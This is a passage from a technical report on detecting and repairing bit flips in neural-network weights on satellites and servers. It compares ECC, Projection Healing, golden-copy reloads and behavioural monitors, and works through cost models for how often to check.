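t_fit = t B Bᵀ

s_i = (t_i − t_fit,i)² / (largest |t_j|)²

The program treats the row as damaged if its highest score is above 0.18 and more than twice the row's average score. It then sets the weights that score above about 0.35 to zero, fits the waves again and replaces those weights with values from the second fit. The second fit is necessary because the damaged weight distorted the first.

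Suppose the only allowed pattern is a constant, so fitting a row means taking its average. A row contains 10, 11, 9 and 10, and flipping the top bit turns the 9 into −119. The average is now −22, and the scores are about 0.07, 0.08, 0.66 and 0.07. The program sets the third weight to zero, recalculates the average as 7.75 and replaces the weight with that value, which is much closer to 9 than −119 is.

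The program repairs activations in a similar way. It can recalculate the waves from a formula, so it needs no golden copy or other stored reference. But the repair responds almost entirely to flips in a weight's top bit. In one set of trained networks, the program flagged rows 77 percentage points more often than undamaged rows when bit 7 of a weight was flipped, and four points more often when bit 6 was flipped. It also flagged 9.1% of undamaged rows, but its changes to those rows increased the networks' error by only 0.5%.

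### How it compares with SECDED

Ma and Bloom tested the method on six tasks: predicting house prices, a synthetic function, the redshift of galaxies, the remaining life of jet engines, the momentum of particle jets, and the heat at which boiling water stops cooling a tube properly. The networks are small, with about 18,000 to 70,000 trained values. For each level of damage, Ma and Bloom simulated 400 random patterns of strikes on each of eight trained copies and took the median error. SECDED used interleaving across four words.

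The next table shows how many times more damage a network could take with each method than without protection before its error rose by a given amount. If strikes arrive at a steady rate, the time between reloads grows by the same factor.

| Rise in error | SECDED | Projection Healing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 times | 2.04 times |
| 10% | 1.43 times | 2.06 times |
| 50% | 1.07 times | 1.96 times |

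These factors compare each network with its own undamaged error, so they leave out any accuracy lost through the special training. Ma and Bloom also add up each network's extra error relative to the best undamaged network, over a range of damage. In the next table, an unprotected network scores 1 and lower is better. The sign-bit version of SECDED protects only bit 7 of each weight, which takes 1.6% extra memory instead of 12.5%.

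| Share of bits flipped | SECDED | SECDED on sign bits only | Projection Healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Up to 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

SECDED is clearly better at low damage. At 10^(−6) flips per bit per day, 1% damage takes 27 years to build up, so a satellite in low Earth orbit would normally stay within the first row. Much of the range in the second row has no practical use, because nearly all the networks are as bad as untrained ones once 30% to 40% of their bits have flipped.

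How Projection Healing compares with SECDED depends heavily on the share of strikes that flip several bits. At the 33% Ma and Bloom assumed, Projection Healing withstood 1.16 times as much damage as SECDED before the error rose by 5%. At 10%, it withstood only 0.75 times as much. The share in Wang and colleagues' model is 15%, which is closer to 10%, so SECDED would probably do better there too.

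Two features of the simulation also put SECDED at a disadvantage. Ma and Bloom acknowledge that their simulated strikes defeat interleaving more often than real ones would. They also apply all the damage at once, so separate strikes can leave two flips in the same word before SECDED can repair either. This would rarely happen in memory that repaired its contents every day. But they also assume that no strike hits the check bits, which helps SECDED.

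A simplified version of RedNet reduced the extra error over the full range by only about 10%, compared with 28% for Projection Healing. This version lacked RedNet's early exits, so the comparison doesn't fully test RedNet. The repairs account for only part of Projection Healing's benefit. Switching them on reduced the extra error by 23% in networks that already had the special training. With repairs on, these networks had only 14% less extra error than networks trained to tolerate faults without the smooth patterns.

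The repairs also take a lot of computing. If the program processes n inputs at a time and repairs the stored weights once every Q batches, a layer with N inputs and N outputs needs

1 + 4k/N + 4k/(Q × n)

times the usual number of multiplications, where k is the number of waves. With N = 128, k = 32 and Q = 256, this is 2.5 times for single inputs and about 2.0 times for batches of 256. Repairing the weights for every single input would take about 130 times the usual number. These figures come from the formula, and Ma and Bloom did not test repeated repairs of stored weights over time.

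### The heat-flux network

The network that predicts critical heat flux in boiling water has 67,257 trained values, or 538,056 bits. At 10^(−6) flips per bit per day, it gains about 0.54 flipped bits a day.

| Protection | Flips before error rises 5% | Time in low Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 1.7 years |
| SECDED | 1,022 | 5.2 years |
| Projection Healing | 1,173 | 6.0 years |

Projection Healing seems to last longest, but its special training raised this network's error by 11.8% before any bit had flipped. It therefore exceeds the 5% limit on the first day when measured against the ordinary network, so SECDED is the better choice here.

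A check that flags every changed bit would raise an alarm about every two days if each strike flipped one bit, or every five days if strikes flipped 2.65 bits on average. It would raise about 130 to 340 alarms over the 1.7 years that the unprotected network takes to reach the limit. Reloading the weights once a year would keep the expected damage below that limit without any alarms.

Such a schedule relies on a median, however, so after 1.7 years about half of the simulated networks would already have more than 5% extra error, and some would have passed that limit much earlier. The time is also uncertain because Ma and Bloom give their orbital rate in upsets, which could mean either strikes or flipped bits. If it means strikes, damage would build up 2.65 times as fast, reducing the 1.7 years to about eight months.

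The result may not apply to other networks. At the same rate, the unprotected jet-engine network would take 64 years to reach 5% extra error. Ma and Bloom also tested only INT8 weights and stored biases in 8 bits rather than the usual 32, which are more vulnerable.

Larger networks trigger more frequent alarms, even if the share of damaged bits rises no faster. An INT8 network with 10 million weights would gain about 80 flips a day at the same rate, so a check on every bit would raise an alarm every 18 to 48 minutes. If that network tolerated the same share of flipped bits as the heat-flux network, it would still take 1.7 years to reach that limit.

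## Stopping, restarting and repairing a model on a satellite

Ground controllers cannot respond individually to alarms that arrive every 18 to 48 minutes. A satellite in low orbit is also out of contact most of the time, so its software has to respond on its own, following rules engineers wrote before launch. Its possible responses range from only logging the alarm to shutting down everything the satellite doesn't need to survive.

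### From an alarm to an action

European satellites follow the Packet Utilization Standard, which divides their communications and onboard functions into numbered services. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional neural network design and evaluation*, describe how these services turn a fault into a response:

1. Service 12 compares values such as voltages with limits set before launch. It reports a fault only if a value stays outside its limits for a set number of consecutive samples.
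2. Service 5 gives the fault an event number, which usually represents its cause.
3. Service 19 links the event number to a recovery action.
4. Another service, often 18 or 21, carries out the action. It may switch a unit off and on again, change its configuration or switch to a backup.

Engineers arrange these chains in five levels, from a single unit up to the whole satellite. A level acts only if the one below it cannot resolve or isolate the fault.

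Service 12 monitors individual values over time, so it can't examine an image. It also misses faults that keep every value within its limits, until the consequences show up elsewhere. A flipped weight is often such a fault, because a network that mislabels a clear image as cloudy still returns a valid label.

An engineer therefore has to turn the result of a model check into a number that Service 12 can read. For a CRC, this could be the number of weight blocks that fail. One sample above zero is enough for an alarm, because unchanged weights always pass. A behavioural monitor could report a 1 for each suspicious image, and Service 12 could wait for several in a row before raising an alarm.

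Gallon and colleagues connected a neural network to this system for a different purpose. Their network checks for accelerometer and gyroscope readings stuck at one value on Astrone KI, a planned spacecraft that would fly over an asteroid like a drone. Its output can trigger a recovery action through the usual services. They tested the network in a simulator and consider the technology experimental until its robustness is proven.

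### What each response costs

According to *CloudScout* (2020), the network on Φ-Sat-1 takes up 2.1 MB and uses 1.8 watts for 325 milliseconds, or about 0.6 joules, to classify an image. The next table gives rough estimates for a network of this size. The reload time assumes that the computer can read from storage at 10 MB per second. The upload time assumes a link that carries 100 KB a day, the figure that *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) gives for a small research satellite.

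| Response | Time without the model | Extra memory or energy | Effect on images | Ground contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm and continue | None | A few bytes | Some answers may be wrong | Only to read the log |
| Repair in place with SECDED | Almost none | 0.26 MB of check bits | None | No |
| Reload from a golden copy | 0.2 seconds | 2.1 MB of protected storage, 0.4 joules | At most one delayed | No |
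| Restart the process | As long as the program takes to start | Energy to start up | Those in working memory may be lost | No |
| Switch to a fallback | Almost none | Storage for a simpler model | More errors | No |
| Enter safe mode | At least until the next contact | Less power than normal | No new images | Yes |
| Upload a new copy | 21 days | 2.1 MB of storage | Unclassified unless there is a fallback | Yes |

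Reloading from an onboard copy takes very little time. At the rate that Wang and colleagues took from Jason-2, 2.1 MB of memory would receive about eight flips a day, and reloading after every flip would take less than two seconds a day in total. A satellite that takes 10,000 images a day has more than eight seconds between images on average, so reloading would rarely delay one.

Flips may also be much rarer than this. *Safe-NEureka* cites a rate of about 5 × 10^(−10) upsets per bit per day in low Earth orbit, roughly a thousandth of the Jason-2 rate. At that rate, the same 2.1 MB would have about one upset every four months.

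A satellite with room to store images doesn't have to lose any when its model is interrupted. The Φ-Sat-1 network, for example, could classify a backlog of 100 images in 33 seconds. Safe mode is much more disruptive because it stops the camera as well as the model and lasts until controllers intervene, so a single changed weight in a cloud detector would hardly ever justify it.

### Restarting or repairing under cFS

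Many NASA missions use the core Flight System (cFS), a reusable set of flight programs. Its standard response to memory corruption is to restart the affected process, according to *Bit-Flip Sensitivity and Selective FP32 Protection for Onboard Neural Networks*, a poster at the Small Satellite Conference in August 2026. The restart interrupts the service and discards whatever the program has computed since it started.

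This matters little for a cloud detector that handles each image separately, but more for a navigation program, which may need many new sensor readings before its estimate of the satellite's position is accurate again. A restart also does not help if the stored file is damaged.

The poster proposes using SECDED to repair FP32 weights in the memory the network reads them from, so the process can keep running. The published abstract gives no measurements of repair time, memory use or accuracy, so the size of the advantage over a restart is unknown. Ordinary SECDED needs seven check bits for each 32-bit word, so the protected weights would take up 22% more memory. A word with two flips would still need to be reloaded from a good copy.

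RADAR's zeroing of weights, LM-Fix's equations and Projection Healing can also repair a model without a full copy. Of the three, only LM-Fix is designed to recover the exact original values.

Repairing weights also does not fix faults elsewhere in the computer. Vargas, Ramos and colleagues (2025) put a BeagleBone Black, an inexpensive single-board computer running cFS, in a beam of 15.9 MeV protons. Besides flips in individual memory cells, they recorded a burst of errors from particle strikes that affected the memory's control logic. If the control logic stays in a faulty state, it may corrupt the weights again as soon as the program repairs them, and the memory probably needs a reset. NASA lists selective power cycling among the measures that make small spacecraft more robust, along with watchdog timers and software that isolates faults. Switching off only the affected board lets the rest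 of the satellite keep running.

### Keeping the golden copy up to date

A golden copy made before launch goes out of date if the satellite updates its model in orbit. SpIRIT did this with a cloud detector of about 2.5 million weights. Joukhadar and colleagues sent up the correct labels for ten images already on board, and the satellite used them to retrain the network's last layer. On 20 other images, the original network classified 2 correctly and the updated one 19. Adjusting the original network's decision threshold raised its score only to 8.

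The comparison used only 17 cloudy images and 3 clear ones, and most of the labels came from weather data. But if the improvement is real, reloading the launch version after a bit flip would do far more harm than most flips. Checking the weights against a hash from before launch would also flag the new last layer as damaged. The satellite therefore has to save the updated layer in protected storage and compute a new hash as soon as the retraining ends, before any of the layer's bits can flip.

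Testing a model after a repair also takes scarce computing time. SpIRIT could process at most 20 images in one run, and Joukhadar and colleagues needed seven runs over several weeks to classify 128 images. A test with 20 known answers would have used an entire run. A CRC over 2.5 million weights takes much less computation and is enough to show that a reload has restored the right bits, although it doesn't test the processor.

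### Waiting for an upload

If the onboard copy is also damaged, the operator may have to send a new one. Mission designers keep models small partly for this reason. Φ-Sat-1's network was limited to 5 MB so that controllers could replace it through the satellite's narrow uplink. Kuva Space (2024) limited its cloud detector to 2 MB, about a million 16-bit weights, because models of tens or hundreds of megabytes far exceed its uplink capacity. ESA lists a looser limit of 50 MB for apps on another onboard computer, the iX5.

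SpIRIT's uplink carried about 100 KB a day at a 20% duty cycle. With one byte per weight, uploading its whole network would take

2,500,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per day = 25 days

Uploading the network in FP32 would take 100 days, and longer in practice because it had to share the link with other payloads. At the Jason-2 rate, about 240 bits would flip in 2.5 MB of unprotected memory over 25 days, so the satellite would have to store the arriving file in protected memory.

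Sending only the damaged part is far quicker. Suppose the satellite divides the 2.5 million INT8 weights into blocks of 1,000 and stores a 32-bit CRC for each block, which takes 10 KB in total. After an alarm, the satellite reports which block failed and the operator sends back 1,000 bytes, or 1% of a day's uplink. The model could be repaired after one or two contacts, even without a golden copy on board.

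Meanwhile, the satellite could send its images to the ground unprocessed. *Advanced AI Deployment on SmallSats* (2026) notes that most small-satellite missions still work this way, although it uses scarce bandwidth and adds a delay of hours to days. SpIRIT could send down only about 1 MB a day, so a full image of 6 to 7 MB would have taken about a week. It could have sent two thumbnails a day instead. A satellite with so little bandwidth needs a fallback that runs on board, such as an older or smaller network. *CloudScout* advises against traditional cloud detection based on brightness thresholds because the filters this method uses take too much processor time.

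### Finding the damaged block

Locating the damage saves even more time in large models. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, look for damaged blocks in language models, which commonly consist of several dozen similar blocks in sequence. Each block adds its own result F_i to the list of numbers h_i that it receives:

h_(i+1) = h_i + α_i × F_i(h_i)

The factor α_i is normally 1. If no clean copy exists, the program sets α_i to eight values from 0.6 to 1.4, one block at a time, and measures how much the model's error on a set of test questions changes. The error changes little if the block is healthy, but if the block is damaged, the error rises sharply when α_i goes up and falls when α_i goes down. The program adds up the sizes of the eight changes for each block and flags any block whose total is far above the median.

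Karamat and colleagues tried this on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, flipping a bit in one of four blocks in each model. The program picked the right block every time. With 32 blocks and eight values, it has to run the test questions 256 times. Two values appeared to be enough, which would reduce the number of runs to 64. A set of 64 questions gave the same top-ranked block as larger sets.

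This method identifies the block but not the changed weight, so the program can only switch the whole block off by setting α_i to zero. That restores most of the model's score on the MMLU exam:

| Model | Before the flip | After the flip | With the block switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

The remaining loss of 10 to 13 percentage points would be too large for many uses. The test flips were also unusually destructive, because Karamat and colleagues chose them with a method designed for attacks. A random flip that lowers accuracy by three points would probably be harder to locate.

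A clean copy of the model makes the search more precise. The program runs the same input through both models and finds the first block where their outputs differ by more than rounding could cause. It then narrows the search to one part of that block, hashes the weight tables there and compares individual weights only in tables whose hashes differ. For a model with 16 blocks, this took about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the damaged table with the clean version restored the original accuracy in every test.

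Karamat and colleagues argue that replacing a whole language model is often impractical, because storage and network links are slow and the backup may be compressed or damaged. That is a good reason to reload only the damaged block, but comparing each block with a hash saved before launch would locate the damage without running either model. The search without a clean copy is mainly useful when nobody has kept a copy or any hashes.

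### Two modes on one chip

A satellite may use the same processor to sort images and to avoid collisions, although these tasks need different levels of protection. *Safe-NEureka* describes a chip design that splits its calculating units into two halves and can switch between two modes. In performance mode, each half works on a different part of the image. In redundancy mode, both halves do the same calculation, one clock cycle apart, and the chip compares the results. If the results differ, the chip repeats that part of the calculation.

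The next table compares both modes with the original, unprotected design. All figures come from simulations. The first three rows are for a single layer of a network, and the last row comes from a faster simulator whose timing is accurate to within about 10%.

| Measure | Original design | Performance mode | Redundancy mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation time | 20.4 microseconds | 21.4 microseconds | 38.9 microseconds |
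| Power | 218.5 milliwatts | 234.7 milliwatts | 241.7 milliwatts |
| Energy | 4.45 microjoules | 5.0 microjoules | 9.4 microjoules |
| Time to classify an image with a small network | Not given | 0.94 milliseconds | 1.83 milliseconds |

Redundancy mode takes nearly twice as long and uses about twice as much energy, so the satellite should use it only where errors would have serious consequences. The additional circuits add 15% to the accelerator's area, much less than a second accelerator would. Software switches modes by changing a setting while the accelerator is idle.

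To measure the protection, the designers simulated 100,000 single faults in each of several tests. In the original design, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result. In redundancy mode, the share was 0.20% to 0.25%, a reduction of about 96%. The comparison does not include performance mode, so that mode's error rate is unknown.

Repeating part of a calculation for a simple layer with 64 input channels takes 150 clock cycles, or 0.3 microseconds at the design's speed of 500 MHz. The designers also simulated a software method that restarts the whole layer after an error. Its speed fell by half at 2,000 faults per second, while the hardware method's speed fell by half only at a million faults per second. Fault rates in orbit are normally far lower than either, so the practical benefit of the hardware method is a short, predictable delay.

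However, running a calculation twice does not protect against a flipped weight. The chip sends the same weights to both halves, so both produce the same wrong result and the comparison misses the error. SECDED protects the weights in the chip's shared memory and its connections in both modes. That memory holds only 128 KB, so most models have to be stored in outside memory and loaded onto the chip in pieces. If a bit flips in unprotected outside memory, the chip will compute valid check bits for the wrong weight when it arrives. The outside memory therefore needs its own ECC or periodic CRC, even in redundancy mode.

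### The consequences of a wrong answer

A wrong cloud mask usually means lost images or wasted bandwidth. Φ-Sat-1 was designed to send down only images with less than 70% cloud, so a clear image that the network labelled as cloudy would be permanently lost. The mission therefore set a limit of 1.2% on such mistakes, and the network achieved about 1% in tests before launch. If a bit flip raised the rate to 5%, the satellite would lose another 40 images in every 1,000. Labelling a cloudy image as clear wastes part of the downlink.

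*Safe-NEureka* accepts occasional errors in cloud detection in exchange for speed. This is reasonable for a fault that affects one calculation, but a flipped weight can cause the same error on every similar image until the next reload. If the satellite stored rejected images until the next successful CRC, it could classify them again after a repair, which would limit the damage.

A missed disaster alert is harder to put right. If a wildfire detector fails for six hours, the satellite can reprocess the images afterwards, but the warning may arrive too late to be useful. The people waiting for alerts also cannot tell a failed detector from a day without fires. The satellite could help by sending a short status message with the time of the last successful check. After an alarm, it is better to reload the weights at once and rerun the latest images than to stop the detector, which would then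 miss every fire. If the reload fails, the satellite can keep sending alerts marked as unverified, because a person on the ground can dismiss a false one.

A wrong manoeuvre can destroy the satellite. *Safe-NEureka* warns that a single bit flip could hide an approaching object or produce a wrong command. A thruster firing is irreversible, so the software should check the weights and repeat the calculation first. A planned manoeuvre leaves time for this, because a CRC over a few megabytes takes well under a second on most processors.

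Continuous control is more difficult because a program that adjusts the satellite's orientation several times a second cannot stop for a restart. According to the cFS poster, the control loop acts on whatever the damaged network returns. Such a system needs ECC that repairs weights as the processor reads them, and a simple conventional controller to take over if the repair fails.

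## When checking every bit pays

Reloading a model after every changed bit mostly repairs harmless flips. Waiting until the model's behaviour changes avoids those reloads, but critical flips stay in memory longer, and the monitor misses some of them. The better choice depends on how much time and computing a reload takes and how much damage it prevents.

### The cost of a flip

The comparison here is a simplification worked out for this purpose, not a published method. It uses eight quantities:

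| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Flips per hour |
| p | Share of flips that are critical |
| R | Cost of restoring the weights once |
| D | Damage per hour while a critical flip is in memory |
| c | Coverage of the behavioural monitor |
| s | Average delay before the integrity check detects a flip |
| m | Average delay before the monitor detects a critical flip, if it does |
| L | Average time from a flip to the next scheduled reload |

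R and D have to be in the same unit, such as lost images or money. If the operator reloads the model every T hours anyway, L is T/2.

With an integrity check, every flip leads to a restore, and a critical flip also does damage for s hours. The average cost per flip is

R + pDs

With a monitor, a harmless flip costs nothing. A critical flip that the monitor detects costs one restore and m hours of damage, while one that it misses does damage for L hours. The average cost per flip is

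pcR + pD[cm + (1 − c)L]

Restoring after every flip is therefore cheaper if

R(1 − pc) < pD[cm + (1 − c)L − s]

The left side is the cost of the extra restores, and the right side is the damage they prevent. The flip rate r cancels because both are proportional to the number of flips.

In a hypothetical case, a satellite takes 10,000 images a day and runs a 2.1 MB cloud filter that gains eight flips a day, about the Jason-2 rate. We assume that 1% of flips are critical and that a critical flip makes the filter discard another 4% of images, or 17 an hour. An hourly CRC gives s = 0.5. The monitor detects 90% of critical flips after an average of one hour, and a daily reload gives L = 12. Reloading delays at most one image, and we count a delayed image as a hundredth of a lost one.

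The extra restores then lose about 0.01 images per flip but prevent a loss of 0.01 × 17 × (0.9 + 1.2 − 0.5), or 0.27 images. Restoring after every flip would still be worthwhile if only one flip in 2,700 were critical.

### Running costs and false alarms

Let k_s and k_m be the hourly running costs of the integrity check and the monitor. If the monitor raises f false alarms an hour and each costs A, restoring after every flip is cheaper if

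k_s − k_m + rR(1 − pc) < fA + rpD[cm + (1 − c)L − s]

The result now depends on the flip rate. When flips are rare, the resources used to run the checks and the false alarms determine the result, because the satellite has to deal with both even when nothing flips.

A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of the cloud filter's images will do so about four times an hour. If each alarm triggers a quick reload, only 0.04 images are lost an hour. If each triggers a restart that loses five images from working memory, the loss is 21 images an hour, more than a critical flip causes.

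The formula overstates the harm from flips the monitor misses, because it assumes that each one stays in memory until the next scheduled reload. A reload after any other alarm also removes it. With four false alarms an hour, a missed flip would last only about 15 minutes.

### Detection without an immediate restore

The operator can choose the check and the response separately, although so far in this report each alarm has led to an immediate restore. After an integrity check finds a flip, the software can repair the bit in place, reload the weights later or just log the flip.

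Repairing in place makes R almost zero, so little offsets the damage prevented. Waiting w hours before a restore adds pDw to the average loss per flip. Suppose restarting the cloud filter immediately would lose five images, but a restart six hours later, when the camera is off, would lose none. The wait itself would lose 0.01 × 17 × 6, or about one image on average, so waiting is better. Logging does not reduce the damage, but it records which bits flipped and when.

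The software can also look up the changed bit in a list of bits that matter. Martin and George (2012), in *Scrubbing Optimization via Availability Prediction (SOAP) for Reconfigurable Space Computing*, modelled this for FPGAs, chips whose circuits depend on bits in a configuration memory. Like trained weights, these bits normally stay fixed and have a golden copy. For missions that would otherwise reset the system after every detected bit flip, resetting only when the circuit uses the flipped bit added roughly one "nine" of availability. An increase from 99.99% to 99.999%, for example, cuts downtime from 53 minutes a year to five.

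That gain follows almost directly from assuming that a circuit uses 10% of the bits, since this removes nine resets in ten. The neural-network accelerator tested in *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) used just under 20%, which would remove about four in five. A design tool can list the configuration bits a circuit uses, but finding the critical weight bits requires flipping bits in tests, and the resulting list is valid only for the tolerance and test inputs used.

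Data-centre graphics processors already separate detection from response. According to NVIDIA (2022), when the A100 or H100 detects a memory error that ECC cannot repair, it normally stops only the affected application. The driver marks the faulty memory page as unusable, and the processor replaces the faulty row with a spare at its next reset, which can wait for routine maintenance. On earlier processors, such an error affected every running application.

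### Four cases

The next table applies the first inequality to four cases. All the inputs are assumptions.

| | Cloud filter | Collision avoidance | Language model on shared servers | Model file at loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of cost | Lost image | Dollar | Delayed request | Delayed request |
| Restore (R) | 0.01 | 20 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Critical share (p) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Damage per hour (D) | 17 | 120 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
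| Monitor's coverage (c) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Monitor's delay (m) | 1 hour | 12 hours | 0.5 hours | None |
| Integrity check's delay (s) | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | None | None |
| Time to scheduled reload (L) | 12 hours | 84 hours | 360 hours | 720 hours |
| Cost of extra restores per flip | 0.01 | 20 | 1,180 | 5,890 |
| Damage prevented per flip | 0.27 | 22 | 7,870 | 15,550 |

Restoring after every flip is cheaper in all four columns, but modest changes to the assumptions can reverse some of the results.

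**Cloud filter.** The result depends on a quick reload. If a restore lost more than 0.27 images, for example because the whole program had to restart, the monitor would lose fewer images overall. A third option is to reload every hour without checking. This would lose about 0.9 images a day, compared with 0.8 for an hourly CRC with reloads when needed and 2.9 for the monitor, leaving out running overhead and false alarms. Reloading without checking is simpler and loses only slightly more images than the CRC, so it may be preferable.

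Suppose the network makes one collision-avoidance decision a week for a satellite worth $20 million. If a critical flip adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the satellite at each decision, the expected damage is $20,000 a week, or about $120 an hour. If an unavailable network is as dangerous as a damaged one, a ten-minute restart costs $20, and restoring after every flip barely pays. A two-second reload costs only seven cents. Running the CRC just before each decision is better still, because it finds nearly every flip that could affect the result. An operator with only one satellite may care more about limiting the chance of losing it than about minimising the average cost.

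**Language model on shared servers.** A server answers ten requests a second, so a two-minute reload delays 1,200 requests. A critical flip makes 3% of the answers wrong, and each wrong answer is assumed to be as bad as ten delayed ones. Most of the damage that checking every bit prevents comes from flips that the monitor would miss and that would remain until the monthly restart. If the operator reloaded the model daily, the damage prevented would fall from 7,870 to about 360, and the monitor would be the better choice. Daily reloads also delay requests, unless other servers can take over.

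The choice also depends on how often such errors occur. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites a 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 processors, in which memory errors that ECC could not repair caused 72 interruptions. That is one every 18 hours for the whole cluster, or about one every four years for a server with eight processors. At that rate, the 7,870 delayed requests in the table average about 0.2 an hour. A monitor that used 1% of the server's capacity would reduce the number of requests it could handle by 360 an hour, so these errors alone would not justify it. The count excludes faults in the processor and memory errors that the hardware failed to detect.

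*RangeGuard* also cites a two-year study of 15,000 Huawei accelerators whose older type of stacked memory had far more errors, an average of 35 per device per month. With eight devices, a two-minute restart after each error would take more than nine hours a month, but ECC can repair most single flips without one. The average may overstate the problem for a typical device because one permanent fault can produce many errors.

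A model file can be checked at loading with a hash, or by running a set of test inputs with known answers once before the model goes into service. The hash is the better choice, even if fetching a good copy takes ten minutes and delays 6,000 requests. An older process can prevent that delay by answering requests in the meantime. Test inputs are still worth running to check the hardware and software.

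### How often to check

The same approach gives a formula for the interval between checks. If each check costs V and takes place every T hours, the average cost per hour, apart from restores, is

V/T + rpDT/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at

T = √(2V / (rpD))

The formula also works for reloading without a check, with R in place of V. For the cloud filter, with R at 0.01 images, the best interval is about 36 minutes. If a solar storm made flips a hundred times as frequent, the best interval would shrink tenfold, to under four minutes. *Optimal control of latent fault accumulation* (Iacoponi, 1989) studied satellite memory whose error rate changes by orders of magnitude over a mission, whereas earlier models had assumed a constant rate.

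Supercomputer operators use a similar formula to decide how often to save checkpoints, which let a long calculation resume after a crash. If saving a checkpoint takes C hours and errors occur every μ hours on average, the best interval between checkpoints is approximately √(2Cμ) hours. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) credits this result to Young, and Daly later refined it. For a training run that stops every 18 hours and takes one minute to save a checkpoint, the interval is about 46 minutes.

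Young's formula assumes that the program notices an error at once, which is true of a crash but not of a silently flipped bit. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors*, give the corresponding interval for silent errors, with an exact check of cost V before each checkpoint:

T = √(μ(V + C))

The factor of 2 disappears because a crash loses half an interval of work on average, while a silent error found at the end loses the whole interval. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), which applies the same theory to AI agents, gives the same explanation. If checking and saving together take one minute, the interval in the training example falls to 33 minutes. A satellite operator who must discard every result since the last successful check should shorten the interval by the same factor of √2.

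Bautista-Gomez and colleagues also studied faster checks that miss some errors. They found that when errors are rare, the best schedule leaves out any check that raises false alarms, because each false alarm makes the program repeat good work. They assumed that an exact check is available and that every alarm sends the program back to the last checkpoint. A monitor can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a CRC and the weights are reloaded only if the CRC fails.

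Even a check without false alarms has to be fast to be worth adding. By their criterion, one that detects half of all errors helps only if it takes less than a sixth of the combined time of an exact check and a checkpoint. Exact checks are often slow in scientific computing because the data changes constantly, but a CRC over fixed weights takes little time.

In *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) consider calculations with no exact check. They assume that an error grows, so that a partial check is certain to find it within a known number of steps. In their simplest scheme, the program keeps two checkpoints, because the newer one may contain an error still too small to detect. The same precaution makes sense for a network that continues to learn in orbit. It doesn't make a monitor of fixed weights reliable, because a flip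 that affects one image in 10,000 doesn't become easier to detect with time.

Methods for FPGAs differ mainly in what they count as a failure. Martin and George calculate the share of time a system works correctly. For missions that can tolerate upsets, they found that reloading continuously without checking gave the highest availability, because repairs do not have to wait for detection. Berg, LaBel and colleagues (2013), in *Differentiating Scrub Rates between Space-Flight Applications and Accelerated Single Event Radiation Testing*, focus on preventing the first malfunction, so they advise against scrubbing an unprotected circuit, since a flip can cause an error before the scrubber reaches it.

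Berg and colleagues calculate how often circuits with three copies and a majority vote need scrubbing to stop flips from building up in two copies of the same part. The required scrubbing rate rises with the square of the flip rate. At four flips a day, with 10% of the bits in use, a circuit divided into 50 separately voted parts needs scrubbing about every 50 days, and one with 5,000 parts about every 5,000 days. These long intervals do not apply to an ordinary network, which has only one copy of each weight.

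| Method | What it limits | Assumption to check before using it for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Young's formula | Lost computing time | The program notices an error immediately |
| Bautista-Gomez and colleagues | Lost computing time | An exact check exists, and an alarm means repeating all work since the last checkpoint |
| Benoit and colleagues | Lost computing time | Errors grow until a partial check finds them |
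| Martin and George | Time spent in a failed state | Only one upset occurs before detection |
| Berg and colleagues | Failure of a majority vote | The system keeps three copies |

Different parts of a model can also be checked at different intervals. If two layers take equally long to check but one receives four times as many critical flips, its interval should be half as long by the formula for T. *Scheduling Considerations for Voter Checking* reports a similar benefit for FPGA circuits with three copies. In simulations, checking parts at different rates instead of in turn detected errors 30% faster on average and increased the mean time to failure by up to 100%.

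### Reasons to care about harmless flips

Most random flips are harmless, but they accumulate if left in memory, as they did in the simulations of the heat-flux network, so the operator still needs to reload the weights from time to time. Memory with SECDED needs attention more often, because the code cannot repair a second flip in a word while the first remains uncorrected.

Harmless flips can also be an early sign of failing memory. Boixaderas, Vicente and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field*, analysed two years of logs from the MareNostrum supercomputer in Barcelona. Of 67 memory errors that ECC could not repair, 42 occurred within a day after another logged event on the same machine. But there were about 259,000 such events, including corrected errors, warnings and restarts, so a single event is a very weak warning.

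Repeated flips at the same address are more informative. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* describes how the driver for older graphics processors stops using a page of memory after one double-bit error or two single-bit errors at the same address. The same rule could work for the cloud filter. The filter has about 240 flips a month among its 16.8 million bits, so random flips would hit the same bit twice in about 1 month in 600. A bit that flips twice in a month probably belongs to a faulty cell, and the operator should move the weights elsewhere. A behavioural monitor would miss this pattern if both flips were harmless.

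An attacker may be able to choose which bits to flip, so p can be close to 1. With p = 1 and the other assumptions unchanged, restoring the cloud filter after every flip is worthwhile as long as each restore loses fewer than 272 images, rather than 0.27. Coverage may also be lower than in tests with random flips, which strengthens the case for an exact check with a protected reference value. But reloading the weights may not be enough, because the attacker can flip the bits again.

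### When restoring does harm

Acting on every alarm can waste more computing time than it saves. Boixaderas and colleagues simulated protecting the running job after every logged event, for instance by saving a checkpoint. Without protection, memory errors wasted 74,035 node-hours over two years (a node-hour is one computer running for an hour). The policy cut that loss by 46% when each protective action took two node-minutes, but was slightly worse than doing nothing when each took ten.

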